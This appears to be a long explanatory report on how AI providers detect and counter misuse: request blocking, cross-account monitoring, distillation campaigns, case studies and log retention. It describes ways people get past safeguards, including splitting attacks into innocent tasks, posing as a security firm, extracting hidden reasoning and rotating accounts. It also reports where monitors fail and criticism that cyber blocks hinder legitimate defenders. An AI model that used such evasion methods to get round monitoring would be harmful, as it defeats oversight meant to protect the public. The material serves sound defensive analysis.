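When OpenAI withholds content from users, it suggests they try again with a narrower request. It advises security users to ask for a defensive result and leave out unnecessary exploit details, and biologists to leave out procedures they don't need. OpenAI adds that rewording a forbidden request doesn't make it acceptable, and that even an allowed request may still go unanswered after rewording. This advice suits someone who wants to fix a flaw, but not a penetration tester, who needs the exploit itself.

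If OpenAI repeatedly blocks legitimate work, users can send its support staff the exact message, the time, the model and the request ID. OpenAI's guidance on the checks gives no figures for how often they delay or withhold an answer, or how often they are wrong, so outsiders cannot compare their accuracy with Anthropic's.

### Whether blocking hurts defenders more than attackers

Critics of cyber blocks argue that they mainly stop honest users, because defenders tend to describe their work openly and stop when blocked, while attackers can disguise a request, split it up or switch to another model. The Amazon report gave this argument some support. Anthropic investigated and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws the researchers had found using Fable 5. Every model it tested could also write the one demonstration attack in the report,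 so blocking those requests on Fable 5 would have hindered an attacker very little.

Anthropic's case for rerouting relies on tasks where its best model is far ahead. In one test, it gave models known Firefox crashes and asked them to build working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5) succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. An attacker whose requests the classifier reroutes to Opus 4.8 therefore loses most of the stronger model's advantage.

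The gap was much smaller for finding flaws. In another test, Mythos 5 found a way to crash 80.0% of the target programs, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. By September the newer Opus 5 had caught up, at 79.4% against 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. But according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 built a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

These results support the limits Anthropic set for Fable 5.1. Anthropic now lets the model search source code for flaws, which mostly helps defenders because they are more likely to have the code. It does not let the model write exploits or search compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software and the only form many attackers can get. Blocking source code searches would have denied attackers little beyond what Opus 5 could already do.

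The line still causes problems for penetration testers, who need exploits, and for defenders who have to check software whose source code they cannot see. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, also showed how a determined attacker might work around it. Its testers split attacks into innocent-looking tasks for Fable 5.1 and got a working exploit in four sessions. Each time they needed a weaker model for the decisive steps, and Anthropic expects such models could have done as well without Fable's help.

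Nobody in this dispute has measured how many attacks the blocks prevent or how much defensive work they delay, and those two figures would settle it. The benchmark results are good grounds for blocking exploit-writing by anonymous users but poor grounds for blocking routine searches for flaws. They do not justify treating every account alike, because the same request is much less likely to be malicious from a hospital's long-standing security team than from an account opened an hour ago. Anthropic says it is starting to consider "a range of account trust signals" for Opus 5 and 5.5, but does not say which signals these are or how much difference they make.

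## Finding abuse spread over many requests and accounts

Checking each exchange separately, even perfectly, would miss misuse whose harm appears only when several exchanges are put together. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an Iranian operator who built phishing pages and spying software for use against other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the operator broke the work into ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. The operator also used free accounts in 16 separate organisations.

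Users don't always need to split up a task to hide abuse. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but it had Claude play many of the people on them. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that it was deceiving its customers. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 fake profiles, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them.

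Abusers can avoid detection by spreading their requests over time or across accounts. A few requests a day may never add up to much within the period a monitor examines, and an operator with many accounts can work quickly while each account looks idle. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news.

### From scattered signals to a case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* outlines the company's procedure. Staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is responsible if they can, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned.

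Detection starts with signals that are weak evidence on their own. Two accounts may share a payment card or network address, be active at the same times of day, or send unusually similar prompts, or both may have triggered a classifier without quite reaching the threshold for a block. A shared address could belong to a university, and a shared prompt could be a popular template.

Combining signals gives much stronger evidence that accounts have the same operator. In an invented example, suppose the odds that two accounts picked at random have the same operator are 1 to 10,000. If a shared payment card is 500 times as common among accounts with the same operator as among unrelated ones, finding one raises the odds to 1 to 20. If matching timing is 50 times as common, and independent of the card, finding both raises the odds to 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%. Real signals are rarely independent,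 since colleagues at one firm share both a card and office hours.

The content of the traffic is harder to use because nobody can read it all. Anthropic's summaries of each account's interactions, described earlier, help reviewers see related requests together. Requests to build a login page, forward form entries to a chat app and show the page only to visitors from Iran are each routine web development, but together in an account summary they look like phishing. However, a summary can omit a crucial detail, and a summary of one account cannot connect work that an operator has divided among 16 organisations.

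Clustering can group similar conversations from different accounts. In Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, a model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio turns these descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the conversations are similar, and uses them to group the conversations. A model then gives each group a title and a short description, and arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse. Clio exposed a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts' prompts had the same structure.

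Clustering finds common patterns, so a campaign with only a handful of conversations may never form a group. Clustering also requires the provider to have kept the traffic in some form.

Staff then have to choose which leads to pursue. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, so researchers judge a monitor by how much misuse it catches at a chosen false-alarm rate. Severity presumably matters too, because a doubtful lead about a weapon deserves more time than a convincing one about spam.

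Investigators can also use evidence from outside the provider's own logs. While investigating one influence operation, Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news websites to a single Claude account through their shared hosting. The sites had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Providers can use details from closed cases to build new detectors. Anthropic says it fed the findings from its weapons investigations back into its safeguards, and it recently launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

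### How well detection across accounts works

Researchers have started to measure this kind of detection, mostly on simulated attackers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looked for harmful clusters of questions across a user's separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but attackers who split up their tasks still often got past it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that such monitoring fails when the provider cannot link the identities behind the requests.

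Monitors have more evidence of distillation, because the attacker needs thousands of answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes testing a whole window of mixed traffic against past windows instead of judging accounts one at a time. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, tested a related idea on real chatbot conversations. Khilar added 50 campaign accounts to each week's traffic, each of which sent about as many questions as a typical user. The monitor made a topic profile of every account, compared it with the previous four weeks, and searched for groups of accounts that had moved in the same direction.

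On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had set aside, the monitor caught straightforward campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. In the earlier development weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught essentially none.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of each test population, whereas a campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliably avoided false alarms. A campaign that relays real users' questions may be impossible to detect from the questions alone.

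Innocent users also send similar requests, as when hundreds of students work on the same problems before a homework deadline. A company may also send one template from several accounts. An abuse campaign is therefore detectable only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. When Khilar simulated harmless users running a mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

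When an early version of the monitor raised an alert, almost every account it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Such an alert is still useful if the provider can find the rest by other means, and *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows how to do so from timing.

The method relies on the fact that a campaign's software has to share out its requests. Suppose eight programs take turns using 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before asking again. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the total number of requests in progress stays close to eight. If X is the number of requests an account has in progress and N is the total for the group, Khilar compares how much each varies:

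R = variance of N / sum of the variances of each X

If each of the 40 accounts is busy a fifth of the time, each has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances sum to 6.4. R is the variance of the total number busy at once, divided by this sum. For 40 unrelated people, the variance of the total would also be about 6.4, so R would be about 1. If turn-taking reduced the variance of the total to 0.64, R would be 0.1.

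Other statistics detect other ways of dividing requests among accounts. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method ranked the rest among up to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service within 20 minutes. Its AUC scores ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 for several kinds of campaign software. An AUC of 0.92 means that a campaign account outranks a randomly chosen innocent one 92% of the time. With 3,000 innocent accounts, about 240 would rank above the average campaign account. This is accurate enough to guide an investigator, but far too inaccurate for automatic bans. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several of its own keys also produces the same pattern, because one can tell from timing that accounts share software, but not what the software is for.

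### Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of illicitly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign. Anthropic's current request limit for Fable 5.2 on its Start tier would let one account send that many in ten seconds. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would have cut off almost every business customer. Later campaigns, which Anthropic described in September, also needed little activity from each account.

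| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 a day |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 a day |

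Averages hide differences between accounts, and some of these totals are lower bounds. Even so, many people send a chatbot more than six requests a day. Alibaba's accounts were far busier, but 860 requests a day is still only one every 100 seconds on average. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated users. Its distillation accounts ran about four sessions a day, compared with five for a heavy ordinary user, but differed much more in how often they used the API.

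Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. These services run networks of accounts that Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", because a new account replaces each one it bans. The networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

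The requests still had a pattern. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anyone might send that once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

Each company left other traces, according to Anthropic. DeepSeek's accounts had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to detect, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

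### How far to trust the attributions

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in these attributions and that other companies corroborated some of them. The announcement describes the clues but omits the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its account. Anthropic also has a stake in the claims because it competes with the companies it named and cites the campaigns to support US controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

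Anthropic's claim that the accounts were coordinated is easier to accept than the exact share of traffic it assigns to each company. Proxy networks serve many customers, and Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool Alibaba used also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking two accounts may therefore identify only their shared reseller. Anthropic needs more specific evidence, such as the staff details in Moonshot's case, to identify the company behind the requests.

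*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a sceptical reaction online. Critics pointed to Anthropic's own data collection, including the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it is not evidence about whether the accounts existed or who ran them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the Chinese government has rejected similar claims, which were made in a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms.

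### Making the stolen answers less useful

After the February campaigns, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to spot coordinated accounts. It also shared technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers, and tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that operators of fraudulent accounts exploited most often.

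The trade continued despite these measures. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that appear to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country.

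Another approach is to make each exchange less useful to distillers. They particularly want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, so Anthropic now gives users a summary of it instead. According to 许's Chinese-language news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic measured the effect by training one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on the summaries. The first scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and the second scored 71.8%. The summaries therefore offer some protection, but a rival could still learn a great deal from them.

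Attackers responded by trying to trick Claude into revealing the full text. One lab tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Another common way to extract Claude's reasoning was to alter the part of the conversation that came before it. Anthropic's newest defence, preserved thinking, stops users from doing this. According to 许, it applies to API accounts created after 31 August 2026, which may make older accounts more attractive to steal.

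In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that these methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the result as 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The measure therefore covers Claude's reasoning, and a company could still collect ordinary answers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so a technique that its detectors miss would make the reduction look larger.

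These defences require some developers to update their software to work with preserved thinking, and Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Because distillers pay for access, a provider earns more if it looks less hard for them. Distillers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu, another Chinese company, gave up on copying Fable's cyber abilities and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Its staff thought both were less well protected.

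### Three cases and how they came to light

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and gave it small tasks that hid the larger purpose. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It also alerted victims and the authorities, and disclosed the campaign that November. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working.

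In a biology case from May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked someone from using Claude to write a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators looked further because the applicant planned to work at a military research institute. They found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised the scientists' locations and hid what they were asking by using a zero data retention service, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers.

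Anthropic banned the accounts it found, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned other AI companies and the authorities. The platform's operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its reports. Anthropic was still banning accounts connected to the case when it described it in September.

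The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the original application, and its single flag led investigators to a network. Shutting the network down was much harder than finding it. The bans caused a delay, and Anthropic does not know whether anyone intended to use the research as a weapon.

In the third case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but let others through. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

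Anthropic says it found the group through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but it doesn't explain what first drew its attention or how long the group had been active. It banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and companies. By then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so the bans could not undo the help it had already received.

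### What OpenAI and Google publish

Anthropic's September report covers eight months and seven kinds of harm, from fraud to weapons. OpenAI has published shorter reports more often in 2026, many of them on one or two influence operations. In June, it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which covers two groups of accounts, probably from China. One group posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices.

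OpenAI's reports have a narrower focus and cover more of what happened outside ChatGPT. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a supposed research institute in Israel, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russians had recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the Russians' fake research centre published was the researchers' own work, so monitoring ChatGPT alone would have given a misleading picture of the operation.

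OpenAI also acts against ordinary crime. In August it banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

Google learns of misuse by running its own models, and has reported a distillation campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. It also learns of misuse through the Mandiant cases discussed earlier, which begin when a victim notices something wrong, often a bill. Anthropic and OpenAI usually begin with the offender's account and may never learn whether anyone suffered harm. Counts from the three companies therefore cannot show which has the most misuse, or which is best at finding it.

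### What nobody has counted

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. More cases in a later report could mean more misuse, better detection or simply a longer report. A low number of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found only one of its September misuse cases, a case of distillation, on the Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may have kept offenders away, but the result would be the same if offenders had learned to avoid detection.

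Outside tips show that a provider's own systems miss some abuse. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about repeat offenders there, and a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force.

Such overlaps could support a rough estimate of what is missing. Ecologists use this method to count animals they cannot see. If one search finds A cases, an independent search finds B, and C cases appear in both, the total is roughly:

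A × B / C

Suppose a provider's own detectors find 100 operations and outsiders independently find 20, with five on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 20 / 5 = 400 operations. The two searches together found 115, so about 285 would remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same careless offenders, which seems likely. In its September report, Anthropic credits particular tips but does not say how many operations its own systems had already found when the tips arrived.

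Providers can also systematically search the activity of a defined group of users. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Such a search gives a better idea of how common a problem is than a collection of striking cases, though this one covered only users whom Anthropic had already connected to those institutions.

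## What is logged, for how long, and who may read it

Anthropic could search a month of those users' activity only because it had kept their traffic. Many business customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept no traffic, and in 2026 they objected when it began keeping theirs.

The word "log" can refer to several different records. The provider's abuse-monitoring log contains customers' prompts and the model's responses, so that the provider can look for misuse. A customer organisation's audit trail shows what its staff, software and end users did with the model. A staff-access log lists each time someone working for the provider opened a customer's content.

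| Record | Who keeps it | What a useful entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring log | The provider | Time; account and project; end user's safety identifier; model that answered; prompt, answer and tool calls; classifier scores and any action taken |
| Audit trail | The customer organisation | Time; person or program behind the request; project and API key (by name, never the secret itself); model requested and model that answered; tool calls and who approved them; refusals and flags; the provider's request ID |
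| Staff-access log | The provider, ideally with a copy for the customer | Time; reviewer; customer and conversation opened; the flag or legal order that justified it; the reviewer's decision |

Tool calls are instructions a model gives to other software, such as to run a program or open a file. When a model works as an agent, they matter more than the conversation because they show what the model did.

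If someone disputes the programmer's login question six months later, the provider will probably have deleted its copy, and the firm that built the coding assistant will have only its own audit trail. That trail should include the safety identifier the firm sent with her request. Otherwise, the firm could not trace a complaint about that identifier back to her.

### What stays with the provider

OpenAI can keep its API logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it, or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can keep their prompts and responses out of the logs through Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). The main difference is that ZDR also stops some API features from saving responses.

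OpenAI may still store data from a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), because some features need to save data to work. OpenAI calls this data application state, and ZDR does not cover it for several features. An uploaded file or saved conversation stays on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it. A response the model prepares in the background stays on disk for about ten minutes, and encrypted data from processed prompts can remain on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours. If the model sends data to another company's tool, that company's rules apply.

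OpenAI also scans images from customers with zero data retention for child sexual abuse material. It keeps flagged images for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent cases. A business that has promised its clients zero retention therefore has to check each feature it uses as well as its account setting.

### Who may open a conversation

For the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic says none of its staff can read the conversations it retains by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. Anthropic records each access in a log it calls "tamper-proof", and the reviewers cannot suppress or change entries.

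A log of staff access to customer data deters employees from snooping only if someone else reads it. Anthropic offers eligible organisations access transparency logs, a kind of record that cloud companies use to show customers when staff have opened their data. A bank that receives these logs can ask why a reviewer opened a particular conversation, rather than depending on Anthropic to notice and report improper access.

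The log also has to cover people outside the company. OpenAI uses outside contractors to help with some of its content reviews. Anthropic's log would not show what AWS's own reviewers open on Amazon Bedrock.

### The model that answered

An audit trail needs separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that answered. The most obvious reason they can differ is fallback. They can also differ because providers often offer a model under both a general name, such as "gpt-5.5", and a dated one, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". The provider can later point the general name to a newer version, and a firm that recorded only that name could not tell which version it had used.

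Apps can also choose a model for the user. OpenAI (2025) described a router in ChatGPT that sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models better suited to them. A user who had chosen a model without extended reasoning could get a reply from GPT-5 Instant instead.

API customers should log the model name given in each response, since their own settings show only which model they requested. They should log every turn because the model can change mid-conversation. If their software retries a refused request on another model, they should log both attempts and link them. Each entry should also show whether a classifier stopped the response partway, because a user may have seen the incomplete text.

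Logging which model version answered each request also helps diagnose ordinary faults. If a hospital finds that its summaries of patient notes have become worse, the cause might be a new version of the model or more frequent fallbacks to a weaker one. A log of only the requested model names would look the same in both cases.

### Compliance logs for businesses

Companies that give their staff ChatGPT or Claude don't have to build all of this themselves. OpenAI introduced a compliance API for ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Anthropic did the same for Claude's business customers in 2025. A company can use these APIs to copy its employees' conversations and related details into the software it already uses for archiving, legal searches and security alerts. OpenAI's API platform also has an audit log of administrative actions, such as creating a key or changing a project's settings. This log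 is useful after a theft like METR's.

A log of administrative actions will not show what a firm's own product sent to the model, so the firm has to save those requests itself. Company logs also cannot show work that an employee did through a personal account.

A full audit trail creates its own risk because it collects the company's most sensitive questions in one place. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, customers can manage their own encryption keys, and qualifying organisations can set how long OpenAI keeps their data. These controls reduce the risk on OpenAI's side but don't protect the copy in the company's own archive. A sensible compromise is to keep the full text briefly and the times, names and flags for longer, subject to any legal duty to keep records.

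### Making a log tamper-evident

An ordinary log is a file, and anyone with enough access can edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns a piece of data of any length into a short value. The same data always gives the same value. For each new record, the system calculates:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Each hash therefore depends on the new record and on every record before it.

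A hash chain with small numbers shows how this works. The records come from a staff-access log, where 7412 means that reviewer 7 opened conversation 412. Each hash is the remainder when 37 times the previous hash, plus the new record, is divided by 997. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Record | Calculation before dividing | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7412 | 37 × 0 + 7412 = 7,412 | 433 |
| 2 | 3518 | 37 × 433 + 3518 = 19,539 | 596 |
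| 3 | 7290 | 37 × 596 + 7290 = 29,342 | 429 |

Suppose an auditor writes down the last hash, 429. Reviewer 3 then deletes the second entry to hide that they opened conversation 518. The record 7290 now follows directly after 433, and the chain ends in 380. If reviewer 3 had changed 518 to 519 instead, the chain would have ended in 466. Neither hash matches 429, so the auditor would know that someone had altered the log, but not who.

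The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only 997 possible results. Reviewer 3 could blame reviewer 4 for opening conversation 515 by replacing 3518 with 4515, which also gives 596. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible results, so finding a substitute record with the same hash is impractical.

A strong hash function does not help if the person who alters the log can also recalculate every later hash, as the company that runs the log usually can. Someone outside the company's control therefore needs to hold a recent hash, as the auditor does in the example by noting 429. That hash also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain. Customers and auditors should compare the hashes they receive, in case the company is showing them different logs.

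A hash chain also can't show that a record was true or complete when the system wrote it. If reviewer 3 had used a colleague's login, the chain would preserve the wrong name. If an engineer had read the conversation directly from the storage disk, the log might have no entry for it.

If the chain stores a hash of each conversation instead of its text, the system can delete the text after 30 days and still check the sequence. The system should add a random value to each conversation before hashing it and delete that value with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and test the guess against the hash.

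Anthropic promises that reviewers cannot change its log of staff access, but its help page on data retention does not explain how the log is protected from tampering. Restricting who can write to the log would keep that promise, but would not let outsiders check whether the log had been changed.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the company launched Fable 5. It requires 30 days' retention for what Anthropic calls covered models, which are much more capable than earlier ones and would create more risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The rule made no difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on retention to use the new models. They could do so for a single workspace and keep ZDR in the others, except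 on Microsoft's cloud, where they needed a separate subscription.

Anthropic keeps conversations for at least 30 days, and can keep them longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, and that Anthropic decides what to flag.

The same article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, also declined to run its verified tests on the model, because that would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic. As a result of the rule, Anthropic lost some sales and an independent measurement of its new model.

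Anthropic had expected resistance. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. It also admitted that the rule could put its business at real risk, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's response

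The following week, on 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests but OpenAI's staff cannot see the content.

For ZDR customers, the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI also planned a version in which it would store the data itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. When the system identifies a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the risk's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal can investigate using its own records and choose what to share.

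In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the provider to keep the alert. He added that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In his view, OpenAI's approach moves the work of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

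The disagreement soon narrowed. The day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) alongside Fable 5.1. The Stack, a technology news site, presented EFS as a reason for companies put off by the retention rule to reconsider Claude. Scott DePasquale, chief executive of a security group for large US financial institutions, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that eight of the group's members worked on the requirements for banks, including "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

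Under EFS, customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, with their own keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags directly to the customer. Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store, read and move the data.

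| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | In storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer controls the storage and access to it |
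| What signal leaves | Flagged content can go to approved reviewers | Flags go to the customer; Anthropic's announcement does not specify what Anthropic receives | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI |
| Who reviews flags | Approved reviewers at the provider | The customer's own staff | The customer investigates; OpenAI decides on enforcement |

### The rollout since September

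In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still said that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) would arrive in phases from the autumn. The request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that completing it does not guarantee access.

In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with full ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's normal classifiers and usage policy still apply, and it can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. This is a large concession, because Anthropic had insisted that it needed stored traffic to catch the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic may reasonably think that a bank's internal use carries little risk, but in that case it could have made the same exception in June.

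OpenAI's late November documentation lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing as a setting. To use it, customers must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. OpenAI had promised a technical paper for September, and the documentation now refers to a "Private Safety Processing technical whitepaper" with an appendix on a related setting called Private Retention.

OpenAI's promise of zero data retention (ZDR) is less firm than its August preview suggested, because OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer after giving written notice. Under a setting called Private Retention, it then keeps that customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, but lets nobody read them unless the law requires it. A stricter setting, Safety Retention, applies when OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It lets OpenAI keep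 content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Both companies now offer storage under the customer's control, but both can require retention beyond that.

Private Safety Processing does not cover ChatGPT's individual plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), and ZDR never did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A lawyer who pastes a client's letter into a personal account therefore has much weaker protection than a colleague who uses the firm's system.

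### The privacy objection

The main criticism in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* is that storing data in the customer's cloud does not stop the provider's software from reading it. Monitoring software has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it, so a promise that employees cannot see the text does not mean that the provider's systems cannot read it. The article was published before OpenAI's technical paper was due, and it said that neither company had yet explained how its software would read data the company said it could not see, disclosed its criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit.

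Confidential computing and remote attestation can narrow this gap. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses both in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip, where even the machine's operator should be unable to read the data. With remote attestation, the chip produces a signed statement of which program it is running. A customer's systems could then release the decryption key only to a program the customer has approved.

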